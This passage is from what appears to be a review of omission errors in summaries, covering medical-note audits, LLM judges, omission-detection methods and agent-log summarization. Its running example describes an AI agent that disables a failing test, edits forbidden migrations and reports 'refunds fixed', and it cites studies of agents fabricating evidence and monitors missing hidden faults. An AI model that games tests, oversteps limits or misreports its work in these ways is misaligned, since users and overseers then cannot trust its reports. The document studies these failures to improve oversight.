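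The researchers tested the extraction on 30 consultations they had written themselves, each with its own list of required facts. For the 27 whose extracted lists passed the checks, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts (99.4%). In 7 of the 30 consultations, it also found important facts that the researchers had missed. But its lists were much longer, averaging 42.4 required facts to the researchers' 24.1. A note with everything on an average human list would cover only about 57% of the model's. The researchers narrowed the gap by keeping only "core" facts, meaning those a note must include for a competent clinician not to consider it deficient. This left averages of 24.8 to 32.6 facts per consultation, depending on the type.

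They then repaired the clinicians' notes to match the lists and deleted one fact at a time. This was also difficult, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed verification. In 29 of the 55 failures, some trace of the fact remained elsewhere in the note, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally (some failed for both reasons). Other deletions also removed unrelated information, often because the target was several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history.

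About a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place, as did about half of the critical details that the researchers thought a scribe might get wrong. Because of this repetition, the researchers also built notes that keep a fragment or restatement of the deleted fact. The final set has 298 notes with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact.

The coverage formula handles partly reported items poorly because *c* is either 0 or 1. A summary of the refund log might report that "42 of 43 tests passed". A reader would learn that one test did not pass, but not that the agent had switched it off. Setting *c* to 0.5 for the skipped test would be arbitrary too.

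### Agreement on importance

The researchers also wanted to grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models graded the same 171 details without detailed guidance and agreed on 66% of them. That sounds reasonable until one allows for chance. If both graders call most details critical, they will often agree even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

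Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each grade. The two models had a kappa of 0.177. Given their 66% agreement, this implies a *p*ₑ of about 59%, so they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. In most of the disagreements, the same model gave the higher grade. It graded as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other model graded as supporting.

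The researchers then wrote a rubric with four steps:

1. If the error would plausibly lead a competent doctor, or the next clinician who reads the note, to do something different, it is critical.
2. If it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, it is also critical.
3. If it only makes the note a materially weaker record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

Two graders using the rubric reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details, up from 0.177 before it was introduced. The researchers also changed the details and replaced two successive models from one family with graders from different families, so the increase can't be attributed to the rubric alone. In a comparison closer to the original one, with matched details from separate lists, kappa under the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56. The rubric probably helped a lot, though less than the first comparison implies.

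Agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, either. On 472 details, the rubric raised the share that one model family graded as critical from 51% to 64%, which would change a weighted coverage score even if the summaries stayed the same. A check by a clinician outside the study offers some reassurance. The clinician applied the rubric to 12 errors from the census by Fox and colleagues, giving the same grade in nine cases and differing by one grade in the other three.

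Bedi and colleagues found much better agreement. Two clinicians decided whether each sentence of 46 medical documents was important enough for a summary, and their kappa was 0.88 to 0.96, depending on the type of document. GPT-5's kappa with the clinicians was 0.83 to 0.89. A yes-or-no decision is simpler than choosing among three grades, and GPT-5 had a human-written summary of each document as a guide. But the audit had found material gaps and errors in every clinician's note from one of the three collections, and a shared reference can increase agreement while leading graders to the same mistakes.

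Agreement was lower for omissions, which require judging both whether a sentence is important and whether the summary conveys it. In 15 consultations, one clinician marked 27 omissions and the other marked 31, with 21 in common. The disagreement strongly affected the results for Bedi and colleagues' own system, which flags possible omissions for a doctor to review. On average, it missed 6.7% of the omissions in a consultation according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other.

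### Whether models value what people value

If a language model writes the list of what mattered, what counts as an omission depends on how the model ranks importance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models' rankings match people's. The researchers had 13 models summarize medical abstracts, two kinds of scientific text and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model first drops the information it ranks as least important. For each kind of text, GPT-4o generated questions that readers might have, such as what treatment a study tested. The researchers merged similar questions, leaving 10 to 21, and measured how fully each summary answered them. Eighteen experts rated the importance of the same questions.

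The priorities implied by a model's summaries were very consistent across repeated runs, with an average correlation of 0.98, although the choice of individual claims varied more. But these priorities had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the experts' ratings, close to the 0.22 of a baseline that selected text at random. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.35. Physicians, for example, gave statistically significant results the maximum importance of 5, while the models' summaries implied a value of 2.5. In astrophysics, the summaries gave far more prominence to a study's broader context than the experts did. One expert explained that experts would fill in that context themselves.

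Asking a model directly what is important works somewhat better. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the experts' ratings, but only at 0.50 with the priorities in its own summaries. A model may therefore rate a fact as important and still omit it from its summary.

Part of the mismatch arises because the experts often disagreed with each other, so no model could match all of them. The average correlation between experts was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical abstracts, but 0.26 for sections of computational linguistics papers and 0.16 for sections of astrophysics papers. However, the models' correlation with people was weak even for the texts on which the experts agreed most. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found in 2026 that human summaries were still more informative than models'.

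### Why the reader's decision matters

One objection to all these measures is that a short summary may be right to leave things out. The researchers who built the set of medical notes concede that a concise note can omit facts from the transcript without being deficient. Scoring summaries against a long list of facts penalizes brevity and rewards a summary that buries the skipped test among forty other details.

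The best reply is that a list should contain the facts relevant to the reader's decision. The first step of the rubric already works this way, because it depends on what the next clinician would do. In the refund example, the right score for Summary B depends on who is reading it.

| Reader of Summary B | Change to the original weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who forbade migration edits and must decide whether to release the fix | None | 4/12 = 0.33 |
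| A colleague who only has to decide whether to release it | Migration: 0 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Someone listing which modules changed | Everything except the module edit: 0 | 2/2 = 1.00 |

The objection is correct for the third reader, who needs nothing that B leaves out, but not for the other two, because the skipped test and the timeout could each delay a release.

Experts can also value a summary because it is useful to them, rather than because it represents the literature well. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), one specialist correctly identified the expert-written summary but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges. A doctor about to prescribe a drug needs dosing ranges, but someone who wants to know whether the drug works may not.

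If evaluators choose the reader after seeing a summary, they can excuse or fault an omission by imagining a reader who fits their verdict. Before seeing the summary, the evaluator should name the reader and the decision that reader faces, and list the facts the decision requires. The actual reader can't easily make this list afterwards, because someone who has read only Summary B has no reason to ask whether the agent skipped a test.

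## Why automated checkers miss omissions and what helps

An automated checker that reads Summary B also has the refund log, so it could notice the skipped test. But an omission, unlike a false claim, gives the checker nothing in the summary to check against the log. If it is asked only whether anything important is missing, it may not go through the log fact by fact.

### Finding deleted lines

In 2025, models struggled to find missing text even when the task required no judgement. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a short file-comparison program could have solved every case. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for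 some of the models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Models found added text much more easily than deleted text. The researchers inserted text from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes, about as often as they had deleted lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code changes. When looking for deletions without reasoning, the same three models scored 30 to 74 on the poems and 29 to 36 on the code changes. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter looks out of place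 in code and a model can spot it without consulting the original. An extra line of similar code would have been a fairer comparison with a deleted line.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the attention mechanism. When a model produces a token, it computes a vector *q*, called a query, and compares it with a vector *k*, called a key, for each token already in its context. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on token *i* is

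*a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*q* · *k*₁) + … + exp(*q* · *k*ₙ))

Attention weights add up to 1 and go only to tokens that are present. Unlike an inserted sentence, a gap in the edited copy has no keys for a query to match.

To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which should help whatever the cause. The explanation is also incomplete, because a deleted line still has keys in the original, so a model could find it by checking the copy for each line of the original in turn.

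Reasoning models often wrote several times as many tokens as the document contained, and Fu and colleagues think these models may similarly have been reconstructing it. For the two models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised scores by an average of only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per text. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single omitted fact may be especially hard to find.

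Current models probably do much better at this task, and an agent can run a program that compares the files. Neither would solve the problem for summaries, which reword their source and rightly leave out most of it. Fu and colleagues warn that a perfect score on deleted lines would not show that a model can handle omissions in general. Adding the marker would not help either, because a checker would have to find the omission first to know where to put the marker.

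### Judges that read one note at a time

The medical notes with planted errors described earlier allow a more realistic test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* paired every flawed note with a "clean twin", the same note without the error.

The researchers tested eight simple judge designs, which combined three choices. A judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. And it answered once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model without reasoning. The first measure was

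*D* = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

where guessing gives 0.5. Across the eight designs, *D* was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows four of the designs. The last two columns give the share of notes that a judge flagged when it saw them one at a time.

| Judge design | *D*, added or altered content | *D*, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
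|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Even 0.634 overstates how well the judge would do in practice, where there is no clean version of the same note for comparison. Suppose a judge gives Summary C 8.6 and Summary B 8.4, which counts as a correct ranking. If good summaries of other logs score anywhere from 8 to 9.5, a score of 8.4 is no reason to suspect B. Comparing two versions of the same summary removes all the variation between sources, but that variation remains when a judge scores a single summary.

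The design in the last row ranked about 43% of the omission pairs correctly, tied on 41% and got the rest wrong. On single notes, its 8.3% detection rate was not significantly different from its 6.5% false-alarm rate. The yes-or-no judge that also checked completeness flagged more omissions mainly because it flagged more notes of every kind, including a third of the clean ones.

The results for false content have some independent support. On medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, the best design caught 51.3% of the flawed texts at a 10% false-alarm rate. The omission results have no comparable independent test, so they depend on how well the researchers built their notes.

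Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed the gap when tested with two of the eight designs. Its *D* was 0.95 to 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.55 to 0.68 for omissions. However, its completeness judge flagged about 20% of single notes with omissions and only 0.9% to 3.6% of clean ones. This detection rate is low but clearly better than chance, so the GPT-family model's near-total failure on single notes doesn't hold for every model.

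### Remedies that did little

Adding completeness to a judge's instructions raised *D* by only 0.04 to 0.08, and false alarms rose along with detection. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both the detection and false-alarm rates. Asking eight times added about 0.04 to *D* on average. These changes mostly affected how often a judge flagged notes and only slightly improved its ability to distinguish notes with omissions from those without.

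In one case, the wording of the prompt affected how many omissions a judge detected. The researchers work for Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and the prompt for Composo's own judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Removing that line did not help (detection went from 16.4% to 13.1%), but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts, so the improvement did not come from raising more false alarms. However, the researchers consider any false-alarm rate above 10% too high for practical use.

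They also tried GEPA, a method in which a language model rewrites a prompt in response to its mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. On the most promising target, GEPA produced a prompt that gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but scored 2.3 points below the original on 47 others. The 5.2-point gain could easily have been chance, which is a risk whenever a judge is tuned on a small set of examples.

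### Listing the facts first

Replacing the question "is anything missing?" with many smaller questions worked better. The researchers built a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. This leaves about 38 facts per note.
3. For each fact, a judge decides whether the note contains it.
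4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For the refund log, the list would include "the agent skipped a failing test". The judge would then look for a skipped test in Summary B, a task as concrete as checking a claim, and find that B doesn't mention one.

A second method does all this within a single prompt, which came from one of the earlier prompt searches. The prompt tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It performed poorly at first, apparently because the judge could not reason before answering. Given up to 12,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, the judge scored nearly all clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers could treat any lower score as a flag.

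| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

(The single prompt's detection and false-alarm rates count a note as flagged if at least two of three runs flagged it.)

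The pipeline's flags are more useful than its lower detection rate suggests. A reviewer can quickly check a flag such as "The note doesn't mention the clindamycin allergy", but has to reread the whole transcript to check a score of 9.

Both methods miss most omissions, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a note has no omissions. Fox and colleagues' census found an omission in 15.4% of real notes. If the rates in the table held for 1,000 such notes, the pipeline would flag 38 of the 154 notes with omissions and 23 of the others. Of the 939 notes it did not flag, 12.4% would still have an omission, down from 15.4% before the check. With the single prompt, 10.9% of unflagged notes would have one.

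### Why the list helps

How a checker combines the judge's answers strongly affects how many omissions it catches. If it calculates the share of facts that the note contains, one missing fact among 38 lowers that share by only 2.6 percentage points. The share averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with omissions. On one subset of the notes, flagging those with a low share caught 7.6% of omissions at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Flagging those with any missing critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same answers.

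The rule depends on accurate importance grades. When the researchers extended it to facts of medium importance, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because a good note leaves out many such facts. In a blind review of 10 facts flagged as critical, a physician agreed with only 1 of the ratings at first and 6 after a second look, but considered all 10 facts clinically relevant.

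Another experiment separated the effect of having a list from the effect of answering one question per fact. The table gives *D* for omissions in the same subset.

| What the judge did | *D* |
|---|---|
| Gave one overall score | 0.570 |
| Gave one overall score, with the list of facts in its prompt | 0.634 |
| Gave one overall score after reasoning | 0.670 |
| Gave one overall score after reasoning, with the list | 0.699 |
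| Decided separately whether each listed fact was present | 0.786 |

Giving the judge the list accounted for roughly a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. Reasoning also helped the judge detect omissions, but it improved detection of added and altered content too, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

These results might be biased towards the pipeline, because the researchers built the test notes in much the same way, by having a model list the facts in each transcript. The researchers offer some evidence against this. A simpler method, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, reached a *D* of 0.801, slightly above the pipeline's 0.786. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time. The physician didn't know which judgement came from which method,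 but was one of the researchers. The evidence that listing facts helps is fairly strong, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

Stronger models may also have less need for an explicit list of facts. Given the same reasoning budget, a plain completeness prompt did as well as the single prompt above in comparisons between twins (0.670 and 0.669). The researchers did not test whether it would also give clean notes a 10. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, a plain completeness judge caught 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms when any score below 10 counted as a flag. They chose that threshold after seeing the scores, so it may not hold elsewhere.

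### Where both methods fail

Both methods missed nearly every omission when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might leave a finding out of the examination section but mention it in the assessment. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

Whether these count as omissions depends on the counting rule, as in the census. In 55 of 61 such cases, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so the problem seems closer to misplaced text than missing text. Without these 57 notes, the detection rates would be about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt. The single prompt caught 53% of the omissions in which the fact appeared nowhere in the note.

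The pipeline is also poor at detecting false content. It measures the share of listed facts that appear in a note, and adding an invented fact doesn't change that share. For added or altered content, this measure had a *D* of only 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt. Anyone who uses the pipeline therefore needs a separate check for commission errors.

The biggest limitation is that the rates did not carry over to real notes. The researchers tested both methods on notes by commercial AI scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found no error.

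| Method and rule | Notes with omissions flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, original rule | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original rule | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Best of the eight simple designs, original rule | 29.9% | 9.8% |

Real notes generally leave out more facts, so both methods flagged far more of them. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions, because the census used a strict standard and would have missed some. With a new threshold, the single prompt again did better than the simple judge. Its detection rate was only about two points higher, but its false-alarm rate was roughly half the judge's. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with verified omissions and named the verified missing fact in 34 of them, according to an approximate text match.

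Anyone applying either method to another kind of text, such as the agent logs that some automated monitors read, would therefore have to set a new threshold using examples of that text.

### Learning importance from past summaries

The pipeline relies on a language model's judgment of what matters, which often differs from people's. *OmitEHR* instead learns importance from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. GPT-5 mini labeled 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 hospital stays by whether the clinician's summary of the stay reflected them. A much smaller model then learned to predict these labels. For a new stay, the smaller model selects the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include, and a language model checks which of them the summary omits.

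The developers compared this with a version in which GPT-5 mini rated the importance of every sentence. The two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from each version for the same 25 summaries, without knowing which version had produced them.

| | *OmitEHR* | Importance rated by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician, per summary | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians, per summary | 2.84 | 0.68 |
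| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

It also cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, which was 5.6 to 6.7 times cheaper than a version that used the same language model for every step. The language model checks only 100 sentences, so its cost does not grow with the length of the record.

The study measured how many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many omissions the tool missed. The tool must miss some, because the top 100 sentences included only about 52% of the sentences that clinicians' summaries reflected. The average stay had about 220 such sentences, so a list of 100 could not include them all. The clinicians also reviewed no sentences that the summary already covered, so the study doesn't establish how readily they would have confirmed a false alarm.

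A model that learns from past summaries also learns their gaps, so if clinicians routinely leave out a useful detail, the model will treat it as unimportant. The method also needs thousands of human summaries of the same kind of source, which many organizations other than hospitals don't have.

### Changing a fact in the source

Karkehabadi and colleagues start from the source in another way. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. If the summary depends on that fact, its probability should fall. Let *x* be the source and *y* a summary of *T* tokens. The average log-probability of the summary is

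ℓ(*y* | *x*) = [log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …] ÷ *T*

If *x*′ is the source with the fact changed, the effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(*y* | *x*) − ℓ(*y* | *x*′)

A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. If we replace "skipped" with "deleted" in steps 5 and 6 of the refund log, Summary C should become less likely because it states that the agent skipped a test. The probability of Summary B should hardly change because it doesn't mention a skipped test.

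The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary included a fact and the other omitted it or made it vaguer. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without an omission. Guessing gives 0.5. With up to three replacements for each fact, AUROC was 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the model that supplied the probabilities. The best of eight other methods, a small entailment classifier, reached 0.640. With a single replacement for each fact, AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779. It fell to 0.533 to 0.553 when the replacements were meant for a different example, which shows that the result depends on which fact changes.

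However, much of the effect came from changes in wording. When the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one case, replacing "simple" with "complex" produced the correct ranking of the two summaries, but replacing it with "straightforward" reversed the order.

The method also requires a person or another program to choose which fact to test, and that choice is the hardest part of the problem. It needs access to token probabilities, and its performance on long texts is unknown because the researchers used no more than 3,500 characters of each source. Once the fact is chosen, asking a capable language model whether the summary mentions it may be simpler and just as accurate, but the comparison included only small models, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

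### Comparing word vectors

EmbedKDECheck takes less compute and does not need a large language model. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) represent the source and the summary as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for text with similar meanings. They then use anomaly detection to find parts of the source that are unlike anything in the summary. They report satisfactory results on an expert-validated French medical dataset.

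Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted the method to English and tried it on their meeting summaries, where it scored 0.501, no better than guessing. They did not test the original system. Their test was also probably a poor fit for the method, because many of the omissions were small details, such as "a large share" in place of "nearly three quarters", that hardly change what a text is about. On the refund log, such a method might detect that Summary B mentions nothing like the staging check, but it would be less likely to detect the skipped test, because B does mention tests. It also doesn't measure importance, so it could just as easily flag a trivial entry on an unusual subject.

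### Whether people do better

People also miss many omissions, but they do not seem to find them harder to catch than false content, as the models do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors. The LLM judges were good at detecting false content but close to guessing on omissions.

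This comparison is only suggestive because the judges had the full transcript, while the physicians worked without the source document, which makes false statements harder to catch. With the source, people might find many more false statements but only a few more omissions, which would resemble the models' pattern. Other published detection rates for people reach as high as 92%, depending on the task and whether they had the source. The two best methods caught 25% to 37%, which is similar to the physicians' rate but does not show that the methods are as good as a careful reader with the transcript.

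People may find omissions harder to spot than false statements, as *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools in dentistry and other healthcare, points out. Human review still helps overall. The paper cites evidence that reviewing notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, though these figures don't separate omissions from other errors. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

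A reviewer could use the approach that helped the models and list the important facts in the source before reading the summary. In the audits of AI scribes, reviewers with such a list reported proportionally more omissions, although counting rules explain part of that and nobody tested the same reviewers with and without a list. Still, a reviewer who has already written down "one failing test skipped" will know to look for it in Summary B.

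## What the findings on documents predict for agent logs

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from news articles, medical consultations, meetings and books. Agents, however, use their logs to decide what to do next. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting one field from a log can leave a history that still makes sense but lacks something the next operation needs. For example, if a summary of the refund log mentions "a test file" without giving its path, a person can follow the summary but an agent can't open the file.

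### How a log differs from a document

Most of a log is machine output. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that a log of an agent fixing one software bug averaged 48,400 tokens over 40 steps. Tool results took up 30,400 tokens, the details of the tool calls 11,900, and the initial instructions 4,400. The agent's commentary made up the remaining 4%.

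Much of the output is repetitive. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceLite* that 41.75% of the tool results in a coding agent's logs shared lines with another result from the same run. In one log, the agent printed the same list of code changes twice, and the second printout also contained a new error from the test program. In a full version of the refund log, steps 1 and 6 would each list the same 43 tests, and only three lines would differ.

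Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, describe logs as dense with facts and conversations as containing a lot of filler. Logs can be dense even when many of their lines are similar, because small differences between those lines carry much of the information. Zhao and colleagues argue that methods for compressing ordinary language therefore suit logs badly. In a simulated grid world, a model answered 46% of questions correctly from the raw steps that contained the answers, but only 27% to 37% after each of four memory systems had converted those steps into its own stored form.

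Decisive events are also rare. In the *TraceLite* logs, 69.59% of tool calls searched for the fault and 2.51% edited code. Four of the refund log's eight steps change a file, which is unusually many. At a rate of 2.51%, those four edits would be spread over about 160 tool calls. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) judged in *HANSEL* that only about a quarter of web agents' steps were needed to trace or verify the final answer.

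Facts in a log often hold only until a later step changes them. "Three tests fail" is true at step 1 and false by step 6, and the migration differs from its original state only between steps 2 and 3. A command's purpose can also change. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) note in *Graphectory Viewer* that a test run before an edit may be part of the search for a bug, while the same run after the edit checks the fix.

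A later step can also make an earlier fact out of date without any line in the log marking it as outdated. If the agent had edited the refund module again after step 6, "42 tests passed" would describe an old version of the code. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on similar cases in conversations, such as a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Results for logs may differ, but in *AMA-Bench*, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 77% of questions about the order and timing of events and only 66% of those about changes of state.

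Some of the most important facts about a log are about things that did not happen. After step 5 of the refund log, the third failing test never runs again, and no staging check finishes. Entries in the log hint at those gaps, but many gaps have no such entries. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to look at screenshots of a design and to check each page they built against it. 44.5% of the logs showed no sign that the agent had opened a screenshot, and 73.0% showed no sign of the page checks.

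An agent can get a good result even when it skips required steps. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 logs whose results had perfect scores and found that the agent had broken a procedural rule in 48 of them. Some of these rules were formalities, such as a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. But a checker that lists the facts in the source, as the best approach for medical notes did, would not list a step the agent skipped. It would also need a list of the steps the agent should have taken, drawn from the user's instructions or a standard procedure.

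Finally, the agent writes part of the log of its own work. Step 8, "refunds fixed", is the agent's opinion of what it did. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,326 runs by coding agents and found that, on tasks that none of the models could solve, agents often fabricated evidence or presented placeholder output as real results. Commentary may be only 4% of a log, but it probably influences a summary more than its length suggests, because it consists of short statements about the outcome that a summarizer can copy almost unchanged.

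### Six predictions

Together with the findings on documents, these differences suggest six predictions. Some follow closely from the evidence, and others are much more speculative.

1. Summaries will often omit something the user needed, even when the log supports every claim. The inference from the audits of AI scribes is fairly direct because the task is similar, but their omission rates will not carry over. Logs may be harder. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) observes that later questions often depend on details that seem unimportant at the time, such as exact values, rejected options, and whether a value was missing.

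2. Summaries will omit brief events in the middle of a log more often than events at either end. This inference is weak, because the evidence on documents comes mainly from older models and some newer ones seem to favour only the beginning. It is also difficult to test. A log starts with the user's request and ends with the final state of the work, which a good summary would include wherever they appeared. A fair test would move the same event, such as the skipped test, to different positions.

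3. Summaries will omit limits on how the agent should work more often than the goal. Summaries of science often kept the main finding and dropped the conditions on it, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists exceptions to general rules among the first things that compaction discards. This inference is indirect, because a condition on a finding is not an instruction. But logs provide another reason to expect it. Most steps in the refund log relate to the goal of fixing refunds, while the ban on editing migrations appears only in the user's instruction.

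4. Repeated summarizing will compound the losses. The Claude model that paraphrased medical sentences had raised the certainty of twice as many after five rounds as after one. This is fairly direct evidence for distortions and weaker evidence for omissions.

5. Some summaries will be faithful to the log and still false, because they repeat an agent's mistaken note. Some of the conversation summaries that Ramnath and colleagues examined presented a speaker's statement as an established fact. The same thing could easily happen to "refunds fixed", so the inference is fairly direct. How often the resulting summary is false depends on how often agents' notes are wrong.

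6. A judge asked only whether the log supports each claim will pass Summary B. This follows from B's perfect claim-support score. The uncertain part is whether real judges stick to the question.

An experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) suggests that a judge may miss an agent's errors if it sees only the request and the final reply. The experiment simulated a customer-service desk where an agent must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If the agent skips the check but refunds the right amount, the customer gets the same reply as after a correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply therefore flagged these faulty runs exactly as often as the matching correct runs. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all the hidden faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

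When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged the runs with hidden faults 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct runs. A judge with access to the refund log might therefore object to the skipped test without being asked about it. However, Mohammadi's judges had a written procedure to compare the steps with, and a correct run had only about six steps. A real log may have hundreds of steps and come with no such procedure.

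### How losses compound

A simple model shows how much repeated summarizing could matter. Suppose that an agent's history goes through *k* summaries, each written from the one before. If an item survives each summary with probability *r*, and nothing restores it once it is gone, the probability that it survives all of them is

*P*(*k*) = *r*ᵏ

| Survival per summary (*r*) | After 1 summary | After 5 | After 10 |
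|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A summarizer that keeps 90% of the important items each time would do well in a test with one summary, but after ten successive summaries only about a third of the original items would remain. The chance of keeping several facts together is lower than for a single fact. If the skipped test, the migration edit and the staging time-out each have a 0.9 chance of being kept in each summary, independently of each other, the chance that all three remain after five summaries is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%.

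Older items are at greater risk because they have gone through more summaries. The user's instruction is the oldest entry in the log, so the ban on editing migrations would go through every summary unless the agent's software keeps the instruction word for word.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates similar losses for teams of agents in which each tier summarizes its findings for the tier above. A team with two tiers keeps 57.1% of the findings that a single agent keeps, a team with three keeps 32.6%, and a team with four keeps 18.6%. These percentages are successive powers of 0.571, so they illustrate a constant survival rate but aren't evidence that the rate stays constant in practice.

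The model uses the same *r* for every item, but real items probably differ. Suppose that half the items always survive and the other half survive each summary with probability 0.8. The average survival rate for the first summary is 0.9, but after ten summaries 55% of the items remain, compared with 35% if every item had *r* = 0.9. Losses would slow over time simply because fewer fragile items remained.

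It also assumes that an item's chances of being kept are the same in every round. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a case in which they changed. A model kept a growing summary of facts about a user, and a line about a skincare brand gradually moved towards the end. The line was still there at session 30. The summary then exceeded its word limit, the software cut the excess from the end, and the line was gone by session 35. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will accelerate under repeated summarizing, because a mistake in one summary affects what goes into the next.

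The assumption that nothing restores a lost item matters most. Suppose instead that a lost item returns with probability *q* in each round, for example because the agent rereads a file. Over many rounds, the probability that the summary contains the item approaches

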